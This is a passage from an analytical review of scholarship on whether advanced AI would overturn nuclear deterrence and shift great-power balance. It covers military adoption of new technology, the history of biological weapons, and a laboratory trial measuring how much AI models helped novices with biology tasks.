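Fearon's most important limit concerns plans that nobody can test. An attack on a whole nuclear arsenal would involve thousands of uncertain steps and could happen only once. If a plan has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9 percent of the time, the plan works only about 37 percent of the time. For the plan to succeed 99 times in 100, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. Backup systems would improve the odds, but the attacker would still have to know the failure rates, including those that depend on how the enemy reacts. An AI might build a better simulation of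 the attack without anyone being able to tell that it was better.

Fearon also expects people and organisations to slow things down, because even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people who want different things would still have to make thousands of decisions. He cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual preferences into a group decision can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, so even an AI could not find one. But the theorem is not about how quickly a determined government could build drones, especially with the robot workforce that Aschenbrenner expects.

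These limits do not all protect an arsenal equally well. Using a coin flip to decide where a missile launcher goes makes its location hard to predict, but this doesn't help if the attacker can see the launcher after it moves. The impossibility of testing an attack is a stronger protection, because a leader would have to risk the country's cities on a plan that nobody had rehearsed. Fearon presents this as likely rather than proven. He grants that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

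### What the leading AI power could not demand

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion by asking what a state could force a nuclear-armed rival to give up. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that there is a limit to how far such a rival can be coerced, because it may risk nuclear escalation over its territory or the survival of its government. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, but the United States has limited leverage on anything Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. By the same reasoning, a state that leads in AI might win concessions on trade or a distant dispute, but it could not safely demand territory or a change of government.

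Winter-Levy adds that technological superiority does not reliably make opponents obey, even those without nuclear weapons. The United States had far better technology than North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both. It also had a nuclear monopoly for a few years after 1945 and did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union. However, he and Lalwani are less confident than Fearon about sudden change. Lalwani says a jump in AI capability from below human level to far above it within weeks or months could alter the calculation.

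In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the stakes of the AI race depend more on deterrence than on AGI itself. In their view, the winner will not "rule the world" if deterrence survives AGI, but everyone is in danger, whoever wins, if AGI threatens deterrence. States that feared losing their arsenals might let more officers order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. Either step would make accidental nuclear war more likely.

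AI could also produce an outcome between these two, making one side less vulnerable than the other but not safe. Glaser reads Jervis as saying that the less vulnerable side would gain little bargaining power as long as it could still suffer terrible damage. If that is right, the leader in AI would gain much less from partial success against a rival's nuclear arsenal than its military planners might hope.

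### Losses too small for a nuclear threat

Nuclear threats protect only what a state would plausibly risk its own destruction to defend. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Russia had no reason to believe the United States would start a nuclear war over it. They expect a state with AGI to become much better at winning such proxy wars. If China won the AI race, they argue, the United States could still defend its own territory but would lose "the power to police the globe", and it probably could not stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

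This would be a large change in the balance of power, even if every nuclear arsenal stayed intact. Fearon expects defenders to benefit more from AI overall, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross the ground. He still agrees that AI could help a state seize marginal territory from a nuclear power, depending on how much each side cared, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he calls such gains nothing particularly new in military history. That description fits a disputed border district better than Taiwan, whose loss could change how much American allies in Asia trust American protection.

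A state can also attack in ways too limited or too well hidden to justify a nuclear response. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as examples. He thinks that such attacks must carry little nuclear risk below some threshold, but that neither side can be sure in advance where it lies. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to destroy bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its published doctrine allows their use against attacks that undermine its nuclear forces.

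Fearon answers that a state can meet any threat to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. That works against an open ultimatum, but less well against a long series of small or anonymous attacks, none of which is worth a nuclear war. Winter-Levy replies that states have had very mixed results using sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda to coerce nuclear-armed opponents. But those tools are much weaker than the ones a superintelligence might provide.

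Fearon takes the argument about subversion more seriously than the other replies to this view. He expects AGI to help states and small groups spread distrust until a society can hardly act together. He worries more about this, and about weapons of mass destruction spreading to small groups, than about conquest. But he thinks it fanciful that an AI could make large majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more scepticism and division instead. If he is right, an attacker could badly weaken a nuclear power without gaining control of it. Amodei's scenario of a gradual takeover depends on propaganda making people obedient, which is much harder than confusing them.

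### Whether wealth could buy a way out

Fearon's claim about growth depends on his claim about disarming strikes, because wealth could buy conquest if it could buy an escape from retaliation. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost, not physics, has kept states from disarming their nuclear rivals. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten, but only for the country in the lead.

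He illustrates this with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, the side building missiles has the advantage, because each missile costs ten times as much to stop as to build. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the advantage would reverse, but that would require a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. His evidence from two rocket companies does not support even a tenfold fall. Research and overheads made up roughly 50 to 70 percent of their spending, so eliminating those costs entirely would cut the cost of the rockets by a factor of two to three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale identifies a real gap in Fearon's argument, but his figures do not show that AI would give the defender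 the cost advantage.

The late Cold War offers some support for Pimpale's side. In Gavin's roundtable, Austin Long describes Soviet leaders who doubted they could retaliate, although they had thousands of strategic warheads. A Soviet defence adviser calculated in the 1980s that the country's missile forces could hit 80 targets after an American attack, but planners wanted 200. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, blamed Soviet backwardness in computers. Long argues that the prospect of losing this competition helped push Mikhail Gorbachev towards risky reforms at home.

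If Long is right, a technological lead helped change the course of a nuclear superpower without a disarming strike. That is consistent with Fearon's claim about conquest, since nobody invaded the Soviet Union, and an attacker would have had to take retaliation against 80 targets seriously. But the episode counts against any broader claim that wealth and technology stop mattering between nuclear powers. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken existing deterrents enough to set off costly and dangerous arms races, even if states eventually restored their ability to retaliate.

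### Inventions nobody has thought of

Aschenbrenner would say that Fearon's list covers only the methods people can already imagine. A strategist in 1900 could have written a sensible account of the damage no explosive could ever do to a city, and the atomic bomb would have proved it wrong. Winter-Levy acknowledges this problem, and sets aside the possibility that AI will find entirely new ways to detect submarines because that possibility is so hard to reason about in advance.

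Fearon rejects the idea that this possibility justifies a race. He argues that if a superintelligence really could do anything, no government could be trusted with it, including one's own, and the sensible policy would be to stop everyone from building it. This is a good reply to people who want to race for unlimited power, but it does not make an unknown invention any less likely. Goldstein and Salib, more cautiously, think the most common mistake about AI is to underestimate how much it could change things, and the second most common is to assume a godlike machine that can do anything.

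## The view that AI changes power slowly, through economies and armies

Aschenbrenner and Fearon disagree about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear-armed state. Other scholars instead study how earlier inventions increased national power. They find that this usually took decades and that the states that adapted best, often not the inventors, gained the most. They expect AI to work more like electricity or the combustion engine than like the atomic bomb.

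### An enabling technology

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and his co-authors set out this view in a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2018). They wrote that AI is closer to electricity than to "a particular weapon, such as a nuclear device". Past industrial revolutions had greatly changed the balance of power, so they did not mean that AI's effects would be small.

Unlike a general-purpose (or enabling) technology, the atomic bomb needed little adaptation. American crews dropped it in 1945 from a modified version of a bomber they already flew.

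In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz applies his "adoption capacity theory", which predicts how fast a military innovation will spread based on how much money and organisational change it requires. An innovation spreads slowly if each unit is expensive and only armed forces want it, as with stealth aircraft. The organisational change is large if a force has to change what it sees as its main job, or which officers have the highest status. Leading powers can usually afford an innovation but often struggle to reorganise, which gives rivals a chance to overtake them.

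AI's financial demands are hard to judge. Training a complex model takes a lot of computing hardware, but the finished model needs far less to run and can spread as software. Horowitz therefore describes two possible futures. If military AI comes mostly from commercial AI, many countries will be able to copy it, and the competition will resemble the late nineteenth-century rivalry in steel and chemicals. Armies with software of similar quality may then try to win by having more machines. But if the most important military uses, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, have no civilian counterpart, they will be harder to copy. Power might then shift among the United States, China and Russia while most other countries fall further behind.

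Horowitz focused on narrow AI because he thought it would matter most to armed forces over the next two decades. He cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected AI to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. AI has since advanced much faster than such forecasts suggested, so his theory now has to cover systems he did not examine. He did say that being first to AGI would matter only if the leader could make its advantage permanent before others caught up, which he thought unlikely.

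### Ding's theory of rising powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that some states overtake others economically because they spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economies faster. He thinks this matters more than dominating the newest industries, which is the usual explanation.

One of his cases is the period before the First World War, when the United States replaced Britain as the leading economic power. If dominance of new industries decided such contests, Germany should have been the strongest candidate, because it led the world in synthetic dyes, was a leader in electrical equipment, and had the best chemists anywhere.

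Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal. With precise enough tools, a factory can make parts that fit any copy of the product, so workers no longer have to file each one by hand. American gun makers developed this method in the first half of the nineteenth century, and manufacturers of sewing machines, farm equipment, bicycles and eventually cars later adopted it. Britain knew about the method early and bought American machines for its own rifle factory in the 1850s, but British industry as a whole adopted it more slowly.

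Ding attributes the difference to ordinary skills. American colleges and technical schools trained large numbers of competent mechanical engineers, who could adapt the machines to one industry after another. Germany's outstanding scientists were less useful for this. Applied to AI, the theory implies that a country with the best laboratory could lose to one with many more people who can use a good model in a hospital, a port or a factory.

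Ding studies only a few transitions, and the United States also had a huge home market and plentiful raw materials. Those advantages would have helped it grow under almost any theory, and a large market makes installing machines more profitable. The American case therefore supports the claim that leading in invention is not enough more strongly than the claim that wide adoption was the decisive cause.

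Ding and Dafoe extended the theory to armed forces in *Engines of Power*, using electricity as their case. They found that electricity's military effects were broad and delayed, and that many came indirectly through a more productive civilian economy. If AI follows the same pattern, a country's factories and engineers may be a better guide to its future strength than its current weapons. But a richer economy would not by itself let a state overcome nuclear deterrence, as Fearon's example of North Korea illustrates.

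### Why armies find new technology hard to use

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process" rather than the technology. He compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Many of the other security experts they interviewed also named adoption as the decisive factor. One thought officials already had enough information about AI but did not yet believe it "viscerally", and that more hands-on experience might change this.

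Aircraft carriers show how hard a technology can be to assimilate even when everyone knows what it is for. Buying the ship does not give a navy the skills needed to launch and recover aircraft while coordinating with the rest of a fleet. Horowitz writes that the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. China's navy had worked on it for about 20 years by 2018 and was only beginning to become competent.

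Armed forces may also resist a technology that threatens the people in charge. Horowitz argues that the US military adopted Project Maven, which used algorithms to sort through drone video, fairly easily because it did not threaten any powerful group of officers. The X-47B was an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Instead of developing it into a stealthy armed drone, the US Navy spent its money on a drone that refuels crewed aircraft. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for this decision, although the Navy might also have had practical reasons for wanting a tanker.

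Command is likely to need more reorganisation than video analysis does. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) describes older headquarters as places where people collect, compare and interpret information in a fixed sequence. AI-enabled systems move much of that work to machines. An army that buys these systems still has to decide when officers should question their output and who is responsible if it is wrong. Otherwise, it may just produce its old reports faster.

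A technology can decide a war even if armies adopt it slowly. In the mid-nineteenth century, all the European powers had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move and concentrate its troops quickly. Other armies later copied its methods, but by then Prussia had defeated Austria and France, and there was a united Germany in the middle of Europe. That political change lasted much longer than Prussia's military advantage.

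### Cleverness and speed in war

Adoption would matter less if AGI were so good at war that even a clumsy army could win with it. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that it would be that good. He considers the two advantages AGI would have over human commanders, better and faster decisions.

Better decisions help less than one might expect because opponents can make themselves unpredictable, as in Fearon's coin-flip example. Weisiger gives the example of Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but French and British generals could have cut off the advancing army if they had understood the plan sooner. AGI might have found the best available gamble, but that gamble could still have failed.

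A good defence, in which troops spread out, take cover and give up ground when necessary, is also hard to break through, because any force that gathers to attack it becomes a target. AGI might find the route that minimises losses, but the attacker would still lose many people and machines.

Weisiger thinks AGI could outperform people most in cyberattack. He still doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, because it would have no reliable way into systems that are cut off from outside networks. Such systems can sometimes be breached. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems were not connected to the internet, but it did not come close to disabling Iran.

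The rate of production limits how much a fast-thinking army can do. Fast, coordinated drone swarms would attract enemy fire and prompt countermeasures, as drones in Ukraine have led both armies to use jamming and netting, and replacing the losses takes factories and transport. Weisiger adds that much of the benefit of speed would be available well before AGI. A modern army with good ordinary AI might therefore be at less of a disadvantage against AGI than an army with no AI.

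He also expects some obstacles to remain after a battlefield victory, as they did for the United States in Afghanistan and Iraq. If people suspected that friendly messages were an occupier's AI propaganda, they might resist even more.

Weisiger's argument about supply depends on what the AI can produce. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories that make replacement drones, and if that happened quickly, much of the limit on supply would disappear. The argument about unpredictable opponents would still hold, though an attacker with far more machines can recover from a wrong guess.

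### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a report by seven RAND researchers, examines how AI might change the conduct of war by breaking it down into four contests:

- quantity against quality
- hiding against finding
- centralised against decentralised command
- cyber offence against cyber defence

The researchers expect AI to favour large numbers of cheap machines. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they use the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. It measures a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, so a force with three times as many units can match one whose units are nine times as effective. If 300 jets, each nine times as effective as an enemy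 drone, fought 950 drones, the jets' strength would be 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' would be 950², or 902,500. The drones would win with about 300 left.

Pilots used to make large fleets of aircraft expensive. Uncrewed aircraft need no cockpits or life support, and an air force can store them for years like missiles. The researchers estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a fairly simple robotic fighter would. At that price, three robotic fighters would cost about 64 percent as much as one J-20.

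The result depends heavily on the square law's assumption that every aircraft can fire at every enemy aircraft. If the jets could make the drones fight one at a time, strength would rise only in proportion to numbers. The jets would then win easily, with a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950. Longer-range sensors and missiles might let the jets fight that way. The calculation is a good argument for building cheap drones, but it does not show that a swarm always beats better aircraft.

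The researchers expect AI to help both hiders and finders. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to avoid satellites. Combining the reports of many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. ScienceBlog reports this as a mathematical reason why hiders can succeed. The protection is weaker than it sounds, since delivery companies find good routes every day although finding the best one is also NP-hard. Missing information, which Fearon also stresses, limits finders more reliably.

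Missing information is also why the researchers do not expect one brilliant AI general to replace local commanders. Frontline units and headquarters each know things that the other does not. The researchers think armies will still need "mission command", in which senior officers set the goals and local units choose how to reach them.

Their finding on cyberwar conflicts most directly with the idea of a sudden AI superweapon. Attackers now have an advantage because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code. If AI wrote software with far fewer flaws, defenders would gain more than attackers. But the AI tools that protect a network could become targets themselves, and owners would first have to replace their old software. Until they did, an attacker with much better AI might still have a dangerous opportunity.

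The RAND researchers conclude that exploiting AI will be as much an organisational problem as a technical one. An air force would have to accept losing many of its drones and stop adding costly features to each one. That would be hard for the United States, which has long relied on small numbers of excellent weapons.

### What scholars take from nuclear history

Many writers on AI look to nuclear history, though AI may be very unlike a bomb. Hatz found that the 43 works she reviewed use this history to discuss four subjects: how people first tried to control a powerful new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. Her main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ.

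Nuclear history offers both concepts and warnings for thinking about AI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into their idea of mutual assured AI malfunction. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead might fail for the same reason. Still, governments once seriously discussed giving up control of atomic energy, which makes equally ambitious proposals for AI more credible.

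Critics of the comparison stress that AI changes quickly and is hard to monitor. Some writers therefore propose controlling advanced computer chips the way governments control uranium, although chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect. A thief who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can also run the model without repeating the training, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain the nuclear material.

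The scholars Hatz reviews tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, though it could include a race in military AI. This fits Horowitz's view. But Hatz chose works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so they are not a representative sample of expert opinion on how similar AI is to nuclear weapons.

### Whether AI could do the adapting

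Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan present a current version of the slow view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

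The main objection is that AI may speed up those changes too. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could rewrite an army's old software, translate its manuals, train its staff and test new tactics in simulations, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. AI also reaches users over existing networks. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that about one person in ten was using large AI models, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Electricity took much longer to reach so many people.

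Kapoor and his co-authors partly answer this by pointing to a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Reorganising an army is an open-ended task, since the only full test of the result is a war. AI agents also cannot settle who has authority. More programmers would not have saved the X-47B if the obstacle was what senior officers wanted to buy.

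The large existing supply of AI labour offers some support for this reply. Pruet and colleagues estimated that the AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They judged that this capacity had not yet transformed the foundations of national power, either because the models were still too weak or because people had not found the right ways to use them. Only the second explanation supports the slow view, and better models could soon remove the first obstacle.

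How much time agents would save depends on what causes the delay. Suppose an army needs ten years to adopt a new way of fighting, with six spent on planning, programming and training and four on political decisions and construction. If agents did the first part ten times faster, adoption would take 4.6 years. However fast the agents were, it would take at least four years unless they also shortened the decisions and construction. But a rival that did not use agents would still need ten years, so a government that adopted AI better could get more than five years ahead without any jump in the technology itself.

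## What biological weapons have changed, and whether AI would make them matter more

Koblentz (2004) points out in *Pathogens as Weapons* that nearly all the states with nuclear weapons have also worked on biological weapons. Yet biological weapons have not decided any modern war. Some writers think AI could make them the most dangerous of the technologies compared here, because it might let a handful of people do harm that once required a government.

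### The record since the 1930s

Japan made the most extensive use of biological weapons in modern times. During its war in China from 1937 to 1945, a secret army organisation, Unit 731, experimented on prisoners and spread disease among Chinese civilians. Estimates of the death toll range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. China kept fighting, and one germ warfare campaign in 1942 reportedly also made thousands of Japanese soldiers ill.

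The US military badly underestimated this programme until it could question captured Japanese personnel. The Allies overestimated the threat from Germany. Hitler had forbidden the development of biological weapons, but the Allies feared a German programme so much that they rushed to build their own.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, saying that the weapons were unpredictable and had little military use. Koblentz thinks the government also worried that they would spread. The United States already had nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces, so it had little to gain from a cheap weapon that weaker countries could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, but it has no system for checking that states comply. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement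 that would have added one. American officials thought the proposed inspections were too weak to catch cheats but intrusive enough to expose commercial and military secrets.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1989 the director of one of its institutes, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. After hearing his account, British and American intelligence doubled their estimates of the number of Soviet facilities. The programme had given Moscow little bargaining power, since its rivals did not know how large it was. Once they found out, it became a diplomatic liability. Mikhail Gorbachev ordered a halt in 1990, but the general in charge of Biopreparat inserted a loophole into the order and then withheld the order from the institutes it applied to.

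Iraq took about five years to get from research to production of biological weapons. During the 1991 Gulf War, it kept a secret reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads. The commanders in charge of the missiles had permission to launch them if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. Iraq meant the reserve to deter a nuclear attack, but Israel and the United States learned of it only in 1995.

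Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence made the reverse error and believed that Iraq had an even larger programme than in 1991, although it no longer had any biological weapons. After the invasion, the CIA called two captured trailers its strongest evidence of a biological programme. Investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly made hydrogen, probably for weather balloons. Fear of biological weapons was only one part of the case for war, alongside fear of chemical and nuclear ones, but the overthrow of Saddam Hussein may still be the largest political change in which biological weapons have played a part.

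Terrorists have had less success than states. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to spread biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s. It mistakenly used harmless versions, so nobody was hurt, and the authorities learned of the attempts only years later. In 1995 the cult killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. President Clinton then made keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists a top priority. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a medicine factory in Sudan that officials linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda, on evidence that many people have since doubted.

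In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American media offices and senators, killing five people and infecting another 17. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before he could stand trial. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to identify the sender. The letters came weeks after the attacks of 11 September and added to the fears that led to the Iraq war, though they did not directly change relations between states.

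### Why biological weapons make poor deterrents

Some scholars expected biological weapons to matter much more than they have. Susan Martin argued in 2002 that they would let even small states deter great powers. Since they are easier to obtain than nuclear weapons, she thought they might change world politics even more.

Koblentz agrees that a biological attack could, in the right conditions, kill as many people as a nuclear bomb, but he doubts that a state could rely on biological weapons for deterrence. A government that threatens retaliation has to be confident that it will work whenever it is needed. The effects of a biological weapon are delayed and depend on the weather and the victims' health, and no state can test them realistically without infecting large numbers of people. The victim can also reduce the damage with vaccines, drugs and quarantine, none of which would stop a nuclear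 explosion.

Secrecy also makes biological weapons less useful for deterrence. A state has to reveal something about what it can do to deter an opponent, but an opponent that knows which disease to expect can prepare for it. In the late 1960s, for example, North Korea reportedly behaved aggressively because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response. The United States did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully, after which North Korea became more cautious.

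Compellence would be harder still, because an attacker that depends on surprise would lose much of its advantage by announcing its plans.

Koblentz thinks biological weapons could still help a state planning a surprise attack, since it can protect its own troops in advance and choose when to attack. He therefore expects them to appeal mainly to governments that want to overturn the existing order. Such weapons can make wars more likely without giving their owners the lasting safety that nuclear weapons provide.

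### The poor man's atomic bomb

Politicians and experts have often called chemical and biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap substitute for states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. A 1969 United Nations report estimated that biological weapons could cause civilian casualties at about 1/800th the cost of nuclear weapons, though nobody knows how the figure was calculated.

Using data on which states had sought or possessed each kind of weapon, Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, found that states tended to pursue nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together. This suggests that biological weapons were not a substitute for nuclear weapons, since states that pursued a substitute should have had less interest in nuclear weapons. They also found that states that got nuclear weapons then became less interested in the other two kinds, and some gave those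 up.

This suggests that nuclear weapons do something for a state that biological weapons cannot. The Soviet Union is a large exception to the pattern, because it expanded its biological programme when it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Identifying the pattern also depends on knowing which countries had programmes, and governments can badly misjudge that, as they did with Iraq.

Poor Toulabi (2023), in *The myth of the "poor man's atomic bomb"*, argues that Western estimates have long exaggerated the spread of chemical and biological weapons, especially among poorer countries. He examined a widely cited dataset and found that it was based on misread sources and relied too heavily on accusations by the US government. Koblentz wrote that the number of states suspected of developing biological weapons had grown from four to thirteen since 1972. That increase is weak evidence that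 more states had the weapons, because greater suspicion alone could have raised the count.

Biological weapons may have spread slowly partly because they are difficult to develop. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several state and terrorist programmes and argued that scientists depend heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain from experience and find hard to write down. This knowledge often belongs to a team rather than a single person, so an outsider can have the right documents and materials and still fail. Secrecy makes learning harder because managers stop people from talking to each other.

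Her argument matters for judging AI, which can supply almost unlimited written knowledge. If what is missing is practice and good organisation, better instructions may not help much.

### What COVID-19 did to the balance of power

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent evidence of what a new disease can do to relations between states, though nobody is known to have released the virus as a weapon. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. The world economy shrank by about 3 percent in 2020.

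The leading powers were much the same after the pandemic. China contained the virus early, and its economy grew in 2020 while the American economy shrank. At market exchange rates, China's economy reached about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021. Within a few years it had fallen back to about two-thirds because of a property slump, exchange rates and China's long lockdowns. Anyone who judged the pandemic's effect on the balance of power after one year would probably have been wrong.

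Covid-19 disrupted some military operations. An outbreak on the aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* infected more than 1,000 crew members and kept the ship at Guam for nearly two months in 2020. But the pandemic did not stop governments from fighting. Azerbaijan and Armenia went to war that autumn, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

A pandemic can do enormous damage and still leave the balance of power roughly as it was, because it hurts every country. It would shift the balance if one country suffered much more than its rivals. An attacker might try to protect itself by immunising its own people first, but this would be hard to do even openly, let alone in secret. When the United States began vaccinating against smallpox before the Iraq war, it reached more than 500,000 military personnel but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it was aiming for.

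COVID-19 is a less useful guide to a far deadlier disease. It killed a small fraction of the people it infected, and most of those who died were old. Power stations, hospitals and armies kept running because most workers survived and continued to come to work. A disease that killed a large share of working-age adults might cause some states to collapse, and there is no modern case from which to judge which states would end up stronger relative to the others.

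### Mass-casualty weapons in more hands

According to the fourth view of AI's importance, the greatest danger of AI is that it could give many more people the means to kill on this scale. Mitre and Predd include this danger from "empowered nonexperts" in their list of AGI's security problems.

James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that if AGI let people everywhere make and release deadly infectious pathogens, more than one of the world's eight billion people would obviously try. He worries somewhat less about governments, because they can deter each other, may value arms control, and have to keep their own people from getting sick.

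An example with invented numbers shows why he is concerned about access. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out such an attack if able to. If 10,000 people have the ability, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them is willing. If AI raised the number of able people to 10 million, about ten of them would be willing, even though nobody's motives had changed. In reality, some of the ten would fail or get caught, and people who train for years as biologists may be less inclined to mass murder than the average person. But AI might also remove that filter by letting people skip the training.

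Deterrence works badly against such attackers. A nuclear missile has a visible launch point, but a disease may spread for days before anyone suspects an attack. Aum Shinrikyo made about a dozen attempts, yet the world took years to learn of them. Identifying the attackers might not help if they expect to die or have no country to lose. Koblentz adds that some apocalyptic groups might welcome massive retaliation.

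He thinks few groups fit this description. Most terrorists want political change and need supporters, whom they would lose by spreading a plague. By 2004 the few groups with a motive to use biological weapons on a large scale had all failed to develop the ability. AI could give such groups the ability without giving other terrorists the motive.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and another contributor to the collection, argues that AI is already weakening the usual reasons to think small groups cannot carry out sophisticated attacks. Such groups have lacked skilled people and expensive research facilities, and a capable AI could stand in for many of the people. They would need only a "good enough" model, not the best one. Brundage expects such models to spread faster than governments can set up safeguards.

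He also predicted in 2025 that AI would make biological attacks dramatically easier by the end of that year. The experiments described below give little support to that timeline, at least for beginners.

Earlier warnings have also been premature. A review published by the ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, cites an American forecast of a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013. The forecasters thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one and did not consider chemical weapons. By December 2012 a government had used chemical weapons, but no terrorist group had carried out the biological attack they feared.

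### How small groups could affect the great powers

Even a terrible terrorist attack would not necessarily make one great power stronger than another. The fourth view is mainly about whether states are safe, and AI could make all of them less safe without changing their relative power.

Such an attack could still upset relations between states. Koblentz describes "catalytic war", in which a third party secretly starts a war between two others. A group in the Middle East might, for example, attack American forces and make it look like the work of a hostile government. Strategists feared the same of nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The fear faded as the superpowers built systems that could track missiles and aircraft, but those systems cannot trace an outbreak of disease.

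Governments might also attack first. The American strike on Sudan shows that a state may bomb another on thin evidence when it fears what terrorists could do next. If AI made biological weapons much easier to develop, any well-equipped laboratory in an unfriendly country could look like a threat.

Fearon sees some hope for cooperation between the United States and China. Both may want to keep dangerous biological AI away from terrorists, just as the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues treat states and terrorists differently in their strategy. The threats of sabotage they propose might restrain rival states but not terrorists, so they would deny terrorists the means to attack by tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain the most capable models, and requiring AI companies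 to block dangerous uses.

Restricting access to AI is harder than restricting access to nuclear weapons was. Inspectors can look for uranium, and few people have an innocent reason to want much of it. Fearon points out that the same biological AI that might help a terrorist could also bring enormous medical benefits, so governments will want scientists to have wide access. And once a company releases a model for anyone to download, it cannot control how people use it.

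### What the uplift studies found

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI improves a person's success at a harmful task. They measure it by giving AI to one group and comparing its results with those of a similar group that has only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked alone and had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The models came from Anthropic,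 Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their usual safety filters.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could not measure AI's effect precisely. The statistical range runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to raising it about 2.6 times.

The AI group made more partial progress. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were completed by more people in that group than in the other. Combining the results for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful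 than any single AI model.

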